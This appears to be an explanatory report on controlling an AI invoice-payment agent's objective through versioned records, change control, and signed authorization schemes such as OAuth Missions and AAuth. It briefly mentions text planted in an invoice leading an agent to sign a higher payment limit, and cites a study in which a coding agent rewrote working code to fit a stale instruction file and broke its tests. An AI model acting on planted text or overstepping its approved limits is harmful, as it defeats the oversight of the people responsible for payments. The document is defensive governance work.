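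The profile also helped when a model used it to rewrite or block incoming text before the agent read it. In simulated responses, the agent handled 85% of cases correctly, compared with 69% with no protection and 78% with DataFilter, a filter that works from the agent's original system prompt. Completion of legitimate requests fell from 97% to 91%. In all these experiments, a model wrote the profiles and no manager approved or corrected them. The results therefore support giving an objective a clear structure, but the experiments did not test whether approval improves it.

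### What "separate from the prompt" means

A model acts only on text in its context, so a separate record can't replace the prompt, but it can serve as the master copy from which a program or an engineer generates the prompt. In Song's design, the prompt, the tests and the monitoring rules cite the contract by version and rule number, and the contract never cites them. An engineer can therefore reword the prompt for a new model without a change request, but raising the limit in R2 requires a new version of the contract.

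Copty and colleagues tested prompts that a model wrote from the original system prompt and the profile. With these prompts, the share of cases handled correctly rose from 69% to 83%. Two methods that only reformat the prompt, without any profile, reached 81% and 80%, so the profile added little overall. It helped more with out-of-scope requests, where the generated prompts reached 77% and the reformatted ones 72% and 67%. Even with the generated prompts, agents fully refused only 64% of attacks.

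The prompt doesn't have to contain every item in the record, and there is evidence that it sometimes shouldn't. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) compiled 60 requirements for three tasks, such as giving travel advice, and varied how many the prompt stated. Models followed a requirement 98.7% of the time when the prompt stated it alone. When the prompt stated 19 together, GPT-4o followed them 85.0% of the time and the smaller Llama 3.3 79.7%. Newer models can probably follow longer lists, and version 1.0 has only seven rules, but a company's full payment policy could have hundreds.

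Leaving requirements out also carries a risk. The models met an unstated requirement almost without fail in 41.1% of cases, but in only 22.9% when the requirement applied just in certain circumstances, as R4 does. Compliance was also about twice as likely to drop sharply for unstated requirements as for stated ones when the developer moved to a new version of the model. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping a stable full set of requirements, testing all of them in the background, and choosing again which ones to state whenever the model changes. Their full set is effectively a master copy, although they propose it for reliability and not for control.

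The record and the prompt can therefore differ by design, but they can also come to differ by accident. Suppose suppliers complain about late payments, and an engineer adds "treat urgent invoices as a priority, even if details are incomplete" to the prompt. Version 1.0 of the record has not changed, so anyone who audits it will find it in order. If code enforces R4 from the record, the agent still can't pay a supplier with new bank details. But R5 depends on judgement, and the agent will follow the engineer's sentence unless someone checks payments against the record's wording. The opposite failure occurs when the finance director approves version 1.1 and nobody regenerates the prompt.

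Song's remedy is a release manifest, which lists the exact versions of the contract, prompt, model and tools that are deployed together. If the program starts the agent only from such a list, an edited prompt requires a new entry, and someone has to test that prompt against the contract. The manifest doesn't prevent the record's items from being lost later in compaction or handoffs, so the program still has to pin the current ones.

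### The objection that purposes can't be fully specified

Critics of this approach can grant all of the above and still doubt that it captures what the manager wants. Armesto and Kolb give a useful account of what a record leaves open, although they support writing such records. They describe four closure gaps. The semantic gap concerns what exactly the request means, the evidentiary gap which information the agent may rely on, the procedural gap which method it may use, and the institutional gap who has the authority to act. For each dimension i, they define the gap as

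C_i = 1 − P(dimension i is specified well enough for the actions in question),

given the record and the history of the task so far. A gap of 0 means that the dimension is certainly settled. Nobody can observe the probability directly, and they suggest estimating it from signs such as how often the agent asks for clarification or meets a refused permission. How small a gap has to be depends on the stakes. Reformatting a document can tolerate some vagueness that a bank transfer can't.

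Version 1.0 covers authority fairly well, since it names an owner, an approver and a limit, but it covers procedure badly. It doesn't forbid the agent from using a purchase-order number from another order, as the agent did earlier. R7 doesn't prevent this, because it applies only when a rule needs missing data, and no rule mentions order numbers. No rule covers duplicates either. A second copy of a real invoice passes R5 as written, because the company did order and receive the goods.

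Even if the drafter added both rules, the record would still omit something else. Armesto and Kolb accept that some norms are tacit, contested or quick to change, and that a record moves ambiguity into a document without removing it. Too many fields can also make a system unusable or shift the work onto reviewers. They present their framework as a research agenda and report no experiments, so it is still unknown whether closing these gaps reduces failures, or how much effort that would take.

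They answer the objection by saying that unresolved fields become visible, whereas the model would otherwise settle them silently. This is true of fields that someone thought to include. A reader may ask about an empty "approver" line, but version 1.0 has no line for duplicates. Lahiri's case for partial specifications is more persuasive here because it doesn't depend on the drafter foreseeing every gap. A few checks where interpretations are likely to differ can catch misunderstandings even if the rest stays informal. For example, R2 still blocks a €40,000 payment even if nobody has worked out what "genuine" means.

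A partial record also establishes what the company approved. If the agent pays an invoice twice in February, the finance director can see that version 1.0 had no rule against it and that the agent didn't break an instruction or work from an altered one. The company then knows it has to amend the record. If it had only the manager's message and a compacted history, it would first have to settle what the agent had been told.

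## Approving a change to the objective: what configuration management offers

A company that finds a gap in its record has to amend the record, and a careless amendment could do as much harm as the gap. Engineers have the same problem with aircraft, power stations and software, and usually deal with it through configuration management. Most of that discipline also applies to an agent's objective, but some of it relies on facts about machine parts that aren't true of language models.

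### Four functions and one control

ISO 10007, the international guideline on configuration management, and IEEE 828, which covers systems and software, describe four main functions besides planning. Identification means choosing which items to control and giving each a name and version number, such as "R2" and "1.0" in the invoice agent's record. Change control is the procedure for proposing, judging and approving changes. Status accounting tracks which version is in force, which change requests are open and the outcomes of earlier ones. Verification and audit confirm that the approved version is complete and that the running system matches it.

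*Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues, 2011), written for the US standards institute NIST, adapts configuration management to security. The last phase of its process is monitoring, because people also change systems without asking anyone.

NIST requires change control in CM-3, part of SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. According to *CM-3* on the reference site CSF Tools, an organisation first decides which types of change it will control. It then reviews each proposal, approves or rejects it with explicit attention to security, documents the decision, carries out approved changes and keeps the records. For systems whose failure would do moderate harm or worse, CSF Tools also lists a requirement to test changes before finalising them. High-impact systems also need automation that blocks a change until the designated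 people have approved it. xAI had a review process for Grok's prompt but evidently no effective block of this kind.

The first step leaves so much to the organisation that an agency could follow CM-3 faithfully and never count an agent's prompt or objective as something it controls. NIST may close this gap with its planned overlays, which adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of AI system. In January NIST (2026) issued an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, such as a model that forecasts machine failures, and announced a later volume for agents. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), a set of slides from May, mentions more than 500 responses to a call for information on agent security, which will inform the agent volume.

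On 20 October, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), still listed single agents and multi-agent systems as proposed use cases. NIST had just renamed the project to follow an executive order that agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The overlays therefore don't yet require anything of a company that changes an agent's objective, and NIST describes them as optional.

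### Raising the limit from €5,000 to €8,000

Suppose the finance manager wants to raise the limit in R2. The figures that follow are invented, like the company.

The manager files a change request on 1 February 2027. An important supplier has raised its prices, so bills that used to be about €4,800 now exceed the limit and the manager has to pay them by hand. The request identifies R2 of version 1.0 and gives the old wording, the new wording and the reason. Including the old wording lets a reviewer notice if someone else has changed the rule in the meantime.

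The next step is impact analysis, in which someone works out what else depends on the number. R2 has its present limit because company policy requires two signatures above €5,000, so the request can't go ahead unless the board raises that threshold too. If the board agrees, the largest single payment the agent could get wrong grows from €5,000 to €8,000, while the most it could lose in a week stays at €40,000 because R3 hasn't changed. But larger payments will use up the weekly limit sooner, and the agent then has to judge under R6 which suppliers to pay first. Raising R2's limit, which code enforces, would therefore leave more decisions to the model.

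With the payment tool disconnected, an engineer then runs both versions on the 480 approved invoices from the 12 weeks starting 5 October 2026.

| Result for 480 past invoices | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Above the limit in R2, left to the manager | 48 | 24 |
| Held because of new bank details (R4) | 6 | 8 |
| Paid in the week they came up | 426 | 439 |
| Delayed by the weekly limit (R3) | 0 | 9 |
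| Weeks in which R3 forced a choice | 0 | 3 |
| Total paid by the agent | €284,000 | €421,500 |

The agent takes on 22 more invoices, as the manager hoped. But nine invoices are delayed, all below €5,000, and version 1.0 would have paid them all on time. The change helps suppliers with large bills partly at the expense of those with small ones, which is not apparent from the request.

The engineer repeats the run five times. Code decides R2, R3 and R4, so those results stay the same, but in two of the five runs the model picks different suppliers to delay. None of the 22 extra invoices was a duplicate, so the test couldn't reveal that both versions lack a rule against paying the same invoice twice.

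The finance director makes the decision, because the manager who asked for the change shouldn't also approve it. The agent could draft a request, but it shouldn't be able to approve one either. *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* reproduces a stricter NIST control that blocks a change unless two qualified people approve and implement it. The company comes close to this, because an engineer who took no part in the request releases the new version. The director accepts the delays on condition that the manager pays the affected suppliers by hand, and the approval log stores this condition with the test results. The log also helps the company follow a suggestion in NIST's draft *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) that organisations make a human responsible for an AI system's actions.

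For the release, the engineer writes a new manifest that lists version 1.1, a regenerated prompt, and the same model and tools as before. The switch happens on Monday 15 February, so that no weekly total mixes payments made under two different limits. A job already running either finishes under version 1.0 or starts again. Otherwise the agent would have the old limit in its context while the payment check enforced the new one. After the switch, each payment's log entry includes the version number.

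The director and the engineer also agree in advance to return the agent to the 1.0 manifest if more than five invoices are delayed in a week, or if a single payment above €5,000 goes to the wrong supplier. Restoring the files takes minutes, but it doesn't recover money the agent has already paid. The agent's saved notes may also still mention €8,000, so the engineer has to check them and correct any that do.

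### What the baseline has to include

An engineer who manages drawings for machine parts would recognise all of these steps. The engineer can also measure a finished part against its drawing, and two parts that match it are interchangeable. The invoice agent's record determines behaviour less tightly, because the same text can lead to different actions under another model, set of tools or prompt.

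Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, observed this with two coding agents. Such agents read a file of standing instructions from developers, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, at the start of each session. Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which this file asked for one convention while the existing code used another, and had each agent add a feature. Codex CLI, running on GPT-6 Sol, changed working code to fit the file in a quarter of its 80 runs, and the original tests failed after 17 of those. Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, never did this. It pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs, whereas Codex did so in 2. Because the agents differed in both model and surrounding software, the experiment can't show which caused the difference, so there is good reason to put both in the baseline.

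The experiment also shows that a short edit can have a large effect. When Xu and Wu added a 34-word sentence telling the agents to follow the existing code if it disagreed with the documentation, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Larger edits sometimes have no effect. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) compared responses before and after prompt changes in seven software projects. In two of them, the responses stayed the same despite significant edits, such as adding worked examples, and in one the response changed in a way the developers hadn't intended. Seven projects is a tiny sample, and the models were much older than those in Xu and Wu's experiment.

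The length of a text change is a poor guide to its risk. Version 1.1 replaces a single digit. Deleting "Never" from R4 would remove one word and reverse the rule, while an engineer could rewrite every sentence about courtesy to suppliers without affecting a payment. It makes more sense to sort changes by what they newly permit. Code can detect a scope expansion when a numeric limit rises, but the company has to rely on a test run and a careful reader to find one in a reworded sentence.

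In its outline for predictive AI, NIST similarly asks organisations to consider including the software stack, the data and pipeline settings and the model's configuration in the baseline, and warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour. For the invoice agent, the equivalent list would contain the objective record, the prompt, the model version, the tools and the code that enforces the limits. It should also include the model that writes the summaries during compaction, because changing only the summariser made some agents break far more rules in the experiments described earlier.

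Some of these items are outside the company's control. If a provider withdraws a model version, the company can no longer roll back to it. The company then has to treat the replacement as a change to the baseline and test it, even though nobody has changed the objective.

### How people change prompts and instructions now

Studies of software projects suggest that few developers work like this. Tafreshipour and colleagues collected 1,262 prompt changes from 243 open-source projects, up to August 2024. Only 2 of 942 edits to a prompt's components altered the core task, while about 60% concerned the instructions and constraints on how to do it. OWASP's demand that changes to goals go through configuration management would therefore cover almost none of these edits if people took "goal" to mean only the core task. It would also miss the change to R2.

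Developers also left little explanation of their changes. Of 931 commits (saved sets of changes) that altered a prompt, 21.9% mentioned the change in the commit message. Most of these messages were no more specific than "Update prompts". Only 62 commits, about 7% of the 931, described what had changed or why. Some developers may have explained themselves elsewhere, such as in a discussion thread, but someone reading the history later wouldn't know to look there.

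Tafreshipour and colleagues also confirmed 15 edits that made a prompt contradict itself. In one, a developer cut the number of lines of code to write at a time from 400 to 150 but left a closing request for the next 400. The researchers used a model to select candidates before checking them by hand, so they may have missed others. An engineer who edited the invoice agent's prompt by hand for version 1.1 could make the same mistake and leave the old limit elsewhere in the prompt.

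Review seems to be as rare as documentation. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined 2,870 pull requests (proposed changes that other developers can discuss before they are accepted) that changed an agent's instruction file. In about 72% of them, nobody commented on the content, placement, naming or governance of the instructions. One likely reason is that 69% of the requests also changed other files, usually including code, which divided reviewers' attention. The true share without review is probably higher, because the study included only requests that had at least one comment from somebody other than the author, and it left out edits made without a pull request.

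Often there is no obvious person to ask for approval. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,387 instruction files and found that only about 19%, averaged over four file formats, named an owner or contact. Among the 448 files with traceable edits, the median file had two recorded edits and one author. These counts cover only edits from pull requests by coding agents, so they omit changes that people made directly.

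Many projects also keep several instruction files, one for each brand of agent. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of matching sections and judged that 62 could lead agents to behave differently, although none of the pairs flatly contradicted each other. The instructions for Dawarich, a location-tracking app, specify one tool for checking formatting in AGENTS.md and another in CLAUDE.md. A company with several payment agents would run the same risk if it kept a separate copy of the limit for each.

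All of this evidence comes from software development, and a finance department may well be stricter. The counts also don't show that agents do better work under reviewed instructions. *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?* (Voria, Cannavale and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study that would come closer to this question by relating different kinds of edit to the quality of the code that agents write afterwards.

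### Which changes need fresh approval

Putting every change through the full procedure would be slow, so regulators in two fields have looked for ways to identify which changes need a new decision.

Makers of medical devices that contain AI often want to update them, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets them get planned changes authorised in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan describes the intended modifications, sets out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol and the device's intended use stays the same.

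The finance director could have approved a similar plan together with version 1.0. It might let the manager set R2 anywhere between €3,000 and €8,000 if a test on the last 12 weeks of invoices delays no payment that the current version would make on time. The rise to €8,000 is within that range but fails the test because of the nine delayed invoices, so it would still go to the director. A rise to €6,000 might pass. A fixed range also limits how far small increases can add up. Ten increases of €300 would each look harmless, but together they would raise the limit from €5,000 to €8,000.

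Under the EU's AI Act, a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. Once those requirements apply, a high-risk system will need a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial. A company that changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk, for example by having a general office agent screen job applicants, takes on the duties of a provider.

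Paying invoices is unlikely to count as high-risk, but the distinction is still useful. Raising R2 would not change the agent's purpose, but letting the agent pay staff expenses would. However, someone has to judge whether a change affects compliance or purpose, and that requires much of the impact analysis the company hoped to avoid. The FDA's method takes more work at the start but leaves less to dispute later. It suits numeric limits better than rules such as R5, because nobody can state an acceptable range for "genuine".

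The company could combine the two approaches as follows.

| Change | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Lower R2 or suspend payments | The manager acts at once, and the director reviews the decision within a week |
| Raise R2 within the approved range | A passed test run and notice to the director |
| Raise R3, weaken R4 or add a new kind of payment | A full change request and the director's approval |
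| Reword the prompt, with the record unchanged | A passed test run and a second engineer's approval |
| Replace the model or a tool, with the record unchanged | A test run on all rules, repeated several times, and the manager's approval |

A change that tightens a rule gets quick approval because it permits nothing new. The director should still review it soon afterwards, because a tighter rule can do damage. For example, a limit that is too low makes the company pay its suppliers late.

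### What review costs

Version 1.1 alone is hard to justify by the time it saves. Over the 12 weeks of the test, the agent takes 22 invoices off the manager's hands, but the manager has to pay the nine delayed ones manually, so the net saving is 13 invoices. At ten minutes an invoice, that is about 11 minutes a week. If the request, analysis, test run and approval take six hours altogether, the company needs about 33 weeks to recover them, but the record expires after six. The change is worthwhile only if later versions keep the higher limit or if late payment is itself expensive. The first test run also takes the most time, because the engineer can reuse the invoices and scripts for the next request.

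Approvals also become less careful as they become more frequent. People may come to approve changes to instructions by habit, like the users who click "always allow". Yang and colleagues classed 18.9% of human reviews as rubber stamps. Earlier studies they cite found a rate of about 18% for pull requests in general, although the measures may not match exactly. Reviewers therefore don't seem unusually careless about instructions. But tests and compilers catch some of the mistakes a hasty code reviewer misses, and a sentence in an instruction file seldom has its own test.

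A model could review changes more cheaply. Yang and colleagues tested the standard review functions of three coding agents against 1,962 concerns that earlier reviewers had raised and two coders had checked. The agents found between 1.3% and 3.9% of them. They mostly missed points that call for judgement, such as whether an instruction was necessary or out of date. This only weakly supports the title's claim that AI "cannot" do the job, because the agents reviewed whole pull requests, in which the instruction file was often a small part, and stronger models exist than the ones they used. A model asked only whether version 1.1 contradicts itself or permits anything new might do much better. Still, the result is poor enough that a company shouldn't replace the director with a model without first testing that model on the company's own past changes.

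A procedure that takes a lot of work also discourages people from asking for changes that they need. *Agent READMEs* (2025) reports that developers modified between 59% and 67% of agent context files in more than one commit. Companies may update their files less often. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files never changed after the first commit. Some of those files may have needed no change, but agents tend to obey a file even when it is out of date. In Xu and Wu's experiment, 90.1% of the choices made without the added sentence followed the outdated file. The invoice record's expiry date offers some protection, because the manager and the director have to review every rule again by 31 March, even if nobody has requested a change.

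Some improvements take little work. If a program rejects any commit that changes the objective record together with other files, changes to the record can no longer go unnoticed in a large pull request. The approval form can also open with the effects of a change instead of its wording. "Nine small suppliers would have waited a week" gives a director something more definite to accept or refuse than "R2: 5,000 → 8,000" does.

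## Signing the objective and tying the agent's credentials to it

The finance director's approval of version 1.1 is an entry in a log, but the payment system works from a copy of the record. The copy alone doesn't show whether anyone has changed it since the approval. A digital signature lets the payment system check this, wherever the copy came from. Some proposals from 2026 also tie the agent's credentials to the approved task, so that the agent loses access when the approval ends.

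### Producing the signature

A signature covers a sequence of bytes, and programs can write the same record as different bytes, for example with the fields in another order. The first step is therefore canonicalization, which turns a record into one agreed form. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS) sorts the field names and removes the spaces between fields. In that form, part of version 1.0 could look like this:

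```
{"currency":"EUR","expires_at":"2027-03-31T23:59:59Z","per_invoice":"5000.00","per_week":"40000.00","record":"supplier-payments","version":"1.0"}
```

JCS leaves some choices open, so *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) also requires programs to write lists in the same order every time and to reject a record that uses a field name twice. Amounts of money are written as text, as above, because programs don't all store numbers with the same precision. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) avoids canonicalization by having the server keep the exact bytes it hashed and send them in an encoding that other programs have no reason to reformat. This is simpler if one server holds the original, but a canonical form is more useful if several programs have to rebuild the record from their own data.

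Next, the signer combines the canonical record with a label and signs the result. Schrock (2026), in *Bounded Execution Programs for Consequential Agent Actions*, uses this construction:

signature = Sign(private key, label ‖ 0 ‖ canonical record)

The symbol ‖ joins the pieces end to end, and 0 is a single zero byte. The label identifies the type of document, so nobody can pass off a signature on another type of document as approval of an objective.

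The model must not have access to the private key. If the invoice agent could read it, text planted in an invoice might lead the agent to sign a higher limit. A tool that signs whatever the agent submits would be just as dangerous, even if it never reveals the key. The key should therefore be kept on the director's device, or in a signing service that signs only records with a completed approval.

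Suppose someone edits the stored copy so that "5000.00" becomes "8000.00". The old signature no longer matches, so the payment system rejects the record and pays nothing under it. A hash stored beside the record would not have been enough, because the same person could have recomputed it, but they can't make a new signature without the private key.

McGuinness publishes a test case for programs that compute such hashes. The test case is a list of permissions with a limit of $500.00, and its SHA-256 hash is `vUCCfjGulit9u0qJ0Z6pQSNerZtXMqRlfJNCr4PzLro`. A program that reads the limit as "500.0" gets a different hash, so reformatting that leaves the amount unchanged also makes the check fail.

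### Checking the record on receipt

A valid signature on the limit doesn't prevent someone from copying the record to another agent or using it after March. The signed text also has to include the task's identifier, the intended recipient and the expiry date. A hash can't always serve as the identifier, because two tasks with identical permissions have the same hash in McGuinness's design.

A one-time value, or nonce, stops anyone from using the same approval twice. Version 1.0 can't contain one because it has to cover hundreds of payments, so nonces belong in messages that should count only once. In *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), an approver signs a single action together with a nonce and a validity period.

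When the payment system receives the record, it rebuilds the canonical form, checks the signature, compares the task and the recipient with what it expects, and reads the time from its own clock. It must also choose the public key itself, because an attacker could sign a false record and supply the matching public key. In Schrock's bounded execution program, the key identifier in a document can only select from keys that the verifier already trusts.

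These checks still don't establish that the record is current. The signature on version 1.0 remains valid until 31 March, although the director replaced that version on 15 February. If version 1.1 had lowered the limit, someone could have presented version 1.0 to regain the higher limit. The payment system needs a reliable way to check which version is in force, or the agent needs credentials that stop working when the version changes.

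### The OAuth Mission

In OAuth, an authorization server issues access tokens, which are short-lived credentials that an application presents to a service such as a company's payment system. A token lists what the application may do but not which task it is for. McGuinness points out that every token can be valid, and every request within the token's permissions, even after the user has withdrawn the task. A Mission is a stored record of one approved task, and the server issues tokens for that task only while the Mission is active.

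The agent's software proposes the task by sending the server a Mission Intent. This must contain a goal in words, the services the task needs and an expiry time, and may also include constraints, success criteria and proposed permissions. The software sends it directly to the server rather than through the user's browser, where someone could alter it. The server treats the proposal as untrusted and rejects any top-level field that the specification doesn't define.

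The server derives an Authority Set, a list of the concrete permissions the agent will have, from the proposal. If the software proposed permissions, the server can only narrow them, and it must produce the same result whenever the proposal and policy version are the same. The server may also generate permissions from the wording of the goal, with help from a model. McGuinness advises against this where systems from different vendors have to agree, since the result can vary from one run to the next.

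A person then has to approve the derived permissions. The specification requires the approval screen to show these permissions, not just the goal, because they might not match it. If the goal is "pay invoices up to €5,000" but the server has derived a limit of €8,000, every later integrity check will still succeed. The Mission records one accountable approver, so a company that wants two people to approve has to collect the second approval separately.

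After approval, the server wraps the proposal and the permissions in separate envelopes, each naming the type of content and the server. It then hashes the envelopes to produce an intent hash for the proposal and an authority hash for the permissions. The envelopes prevent anyone from substituting one hash for the other or reusing either at a different server. The hashes are separate because the payment system needs only the permissions, while an auditor also needs the task. Neither hash covers what the approver saw on the screen. An optional companion draft adds a hash of the server's record of the screen, but not of the pixels displayed.

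In this design, the director logs in and consents, but the server signs the tokens and the director's own key signs nothing. Each token contains permissions, the Mission's identifier and the authority hash. A payment system that receives only some of the permissions can't recompute the hash, so it relies on the server's signature at the moment of payment. The hash mainly helps auditors later. Anyone who controls the server could create a Mission that no person approved, so the company has to trust the server a great deal.

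A Mission is active, revoked or expired, and it can't become active again once it is revoked or expires. The server checks the Mission's state whenever it issues or renews a token. Tokens the agent already has keep working until they expire, which takes five minutes in McGuinness's example. If the director revoked the Mission at 10:00, a token issued at 9:59 would still work until 10:04. The payment system can close this gap by checking the Mission's state with the server before each payment.

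The server can issue narrower tokens at any time, but it can never add a permission or drop a constraint. To raise the limit from €5,000 to €8,000, the company needs a new approval and a new Mission with its own identifier and hashes. McGuinness leaves the details of linking the two Missions to another companion draft. The company should revoke the old Mission at the same time, or the agent could obtain tokens under both.

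These rules also help when an agent delegates. By default, it can't pass on a permission. If the approved entry allows delegation, the sub-agent gets its own token with the same constraints or tighter ones. In the delegation experiments described earlier, limits often disappeared from the briefs that agents wrote for each other. Here the token contains the limit, so a sub-agent can't exceed it even if the brief leaves it out, provided the payment system enforces the limit.

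### Which of the invoice agent's rules a Mission could enforce

That proviso matters because OAuth services differ in what they check. A payment system that supports the new permission format must refuse a request if it can't enforce one of the constraints. An older one may check only a broad permission such as "make payments" and ignore the limit. McGuinness recommends telling the approver which limits the company's systems enforce.

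R2, the limit per invoice, fits the format well because McGuinness defines a standard constraint for the maximum amount of a single action. The director could approve €5,000, and the payment system could test each payment against that limit. R4, the ban on suppliers with new bank details, has no standard constraint. The company could define its own, but the payment system would need access to the supplier database to apply it.

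R3, the weekly limit, is harder because the core draft has no running totals. An experimental companion to the draft adds them, along with the metering they need. Without that companion, the payment system has to keep its own weekly total. R5 could appear only in the goal or as a constraint written in words. The person approving the task would then read the word "genuine", but no service would test it.

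A duplicate invoice for €3,000 would go through, as it would under version 1.0. McGuinness accepts this and relies on a separate layer to check individual actions.

### A hash of ordinary language

Hardt's AAuth protocol also has missions, but they are far less structured. An agent writes a description of what it intends to do and sends it to a person server, which represents the user. The agent may also list tools and services it expects to need. The user or the server can edit the description before approval. The server then stores the approved text with the agent's identifier and the time, and hashes the stored bytes.

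The hash becomes the mission's identifier and appears in the signed tokens the agent obtains for that mission, so the server can't later attach the same tokens to a different text without detection. The hashed bytes include the time of approval, so two missions with the same wording still have different hashes.

Very little in the mission limits the agent automatically. The list of services doesn't restrict it, and the protocol can't enforce the list of tools because no outside party sees which tools an agent uses on its own machine. The person server evaluates each request for access against the description, the agent's reasons and the history. A service can enforce the permissions in its token, but the mission's wording isn't turned into limits that code can check.

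Hardt defends this by pointing to earlier attempts to describe permissions in a form that machines could evaluate everywhere. One is Rich Authorization Requests, the format McGuinness builds on. It requires applications and services to agree on what every field means, which works for one service but becomes unmanageable across many. Whether an expensive flight is reasonable for a particular trip also depends on context that a fixed vocabulary can't capture.

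This argument is a good one in the case of a travel agent that deals with hundreds of unfamiliar sites. It is weaker for the invoice agent, because one company runs both the agent and the payment system and can define "maximum amount" itself. Leaving a €5,000 limit to someone's judgement in that case would give up a check that code can do.

The two designs also handle changes differently. Under AAuth, an agent whose work has changed sends an update, which may broaden the task. The person server can accept the update on its own or ask the user first. It logs the update with its own hash, while the mission's hash stays the same and existing tokens remain valid. An auditor who reads only the original text can therefore misunderstand what the user approved, and Hardt requires auditors to read the updates too. If the description no longer fits the work, the agent must propose a new mission.

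For a payments limit, the OAuth Mission's rule is safer than AAuth's. If the invoice agent reported that it now needed to pay up to €8,000, an AAuth person server could accept the change without asking anyone at the company. A careful company would configure the server to ask the director, but AAuth doesn't require this. AAuth's update procedure makes more sense when a hotel is full and the agent wants to book a similar one nearby.

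### Signing actions, purchases and plans

Other proposals apply the signature closer to the action. *The Intent Token* (Williams, 2026) describes a signed token that states a class of action, its scope, and its bounds, such as the largest permitted order. Before the agent acts, a checkpoint verifies the token, compares the action's parameters with the bounds, and rejects any token it has seen before. If a check fails, the agent must get a new token before trying again.

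The principal (the person or organisation behind the agent) makes the declaration. By default, the declaration's scope stays fixed for the session. In a second mode, the principal can sign a new scope, and the checkpoint then applies the latest one.

Each token belongs to a time window that lasts 512 seconds by default, or about eight and a half minutes. An invoice agent that worked for eight hours would need 57 of these windows. The director is unlikely to sign 57 times a day, so a service would probably have to do it. The service's signature would show that a request met its rules, and the director's decision would have to be recorded somewhere else, perhaps in the objective record. Short windows suit occasional high-stakes actions better than a routine queue of invoices.

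AP2, the agent purchasing protocol whose payment constraints appeared earlier, uses signed documents called mandates. In the design that Google published in September 2025, a user who is present signs the exact shopping cart after the merchant signs it. A user who wants the agent to shop alone signs an Intent Mandate beforehand that describes the purchase and sets conditions such as an expiry time. The card network and the bank learn from an additional Payment Mandate that an agent took part.

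Signing a finished cart gives the clearest evidence of consent, because the user can see the goods, the seller and the price. If the invoice agent worked this way, the finance manager would have to sign every payment, which would defeat the purpose of having the agent. The Intent Mandate is closer to an objective record, and it has the same difficulty with words such as "cool" or "genuine".

Schrock's bounded execution program is a signed plan in which an authorizer lists the permitted actions, which of them must finish before others may start, how often each may occur and how much it takes from a budget. The invoice agent might have to finish checking the supplier's bank details before it could start a payment. The program also includes a hash of the objective, but Schrock notes that this doesn't prove anyone understood the objective or turned it into the right plan.

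A fixed plan can make budgets awkward because each kind of action has a fixed charge, regardless of the amount paid. If "pay an invoice of up to €5,000" took €5,000 from a weekly budget of €40,000, the agent could make only eight payments a week, whereas version 1.0 made about 35 in the test run described earlier. A program can contain up to 256 kinds of action, so the authorizer could instead list each invoice as a separate action with its own amount, but would then have to sign a new program each week.

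Listing the invoices lets the authorizer limit each one to a single payment attempt, which counts even if the bank's reply never arrives. A failed connection then can't lead the agent to pay the same entry twice. The agent could still pay a duplicate invoice if the authorizer mistook it for a separate one and listed both.

To change the plan, the authorizer signs a new version that contains the hash of the one before. The versions form a chain, and anyone who alters an old version breaks its link to the next. This gives an auditor a more reliable history than a folder of files named 1.0 and 1.1. Because old versions still have valid signatures, Schrock also has the verifier check the program's status with a trusted source, once when it reserves an action and again just before the action can affect the outside world. The verifier proceeds only if the program is active, and refuses if it gets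 no response. A program can resume after being suspended but not after being revoked.

### Who signs, and how far each design has got

| Design | Who signs | What the signature or hash covers | When | How to change it | How to end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth Mission | The authorization server, after a person approves | The proposal and the derived permissions | Hashes at approval; a signature on each token | New approval and a new Mission to widen it | Revoke it; existing tokens soon expire |
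| AAuth mission | The server that issues each token | The approved description | Hash at approval; a signature on each token | Logged update, or a new mission | Terminate it, or let it expire |
| Intent Token | The principal | A class of action, its scope and bounds | Before the action | Sign a new scope | Let the time window expire |
| AP2 mandate | The user, and the merchant for a cart | Conditions for a purchase, or an exact cart | Before payment | Sign a new mandate | Let the Intent Mandate expire |
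| Bounded execution program | The authorizer | A plan with dependencies, ceilings and budgets | Before the plan starts | Sign a version that includes the last one's hash | Suspend or revoke it |

The Intent Token's row follows the draft's text, but the draft's sample token lists a service as the issuer, so it isn't entirely clear whose key would make the signature.

All of these except AP2 are individual Internet-Drafts. Anyone can submit one, it lapses after six months unless its author renews it, and it has no standing as a standard. The label "Standards Track" on the first page, as on the drafts by McGuinness and Hardt, means only that the author hopes the draft will become a standard. McGuinness's draft is a first version from July 2026, and Schrock's program is a first version from August, labelled experimental. Williams's draft reached its third version in September and has a pending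 patent application, which a company should look into before building on the draft.

AAuth is further along but still changing quickly. In April, *AAuth Mission* (Hardt, 2026) gave missions six states and listed no known implementations. The September version of the protocol gives them only two, active and terminated, and lists four implementations. Hardt rates all four as "exploratory", and the descriptions of what they cover don't mention missions.

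AP2 has more commercial support. Google named over 60 partners when it launched the protocol, including Mastercard and PayPal, although a list of partners is weak evidence of how many payments use AP2.

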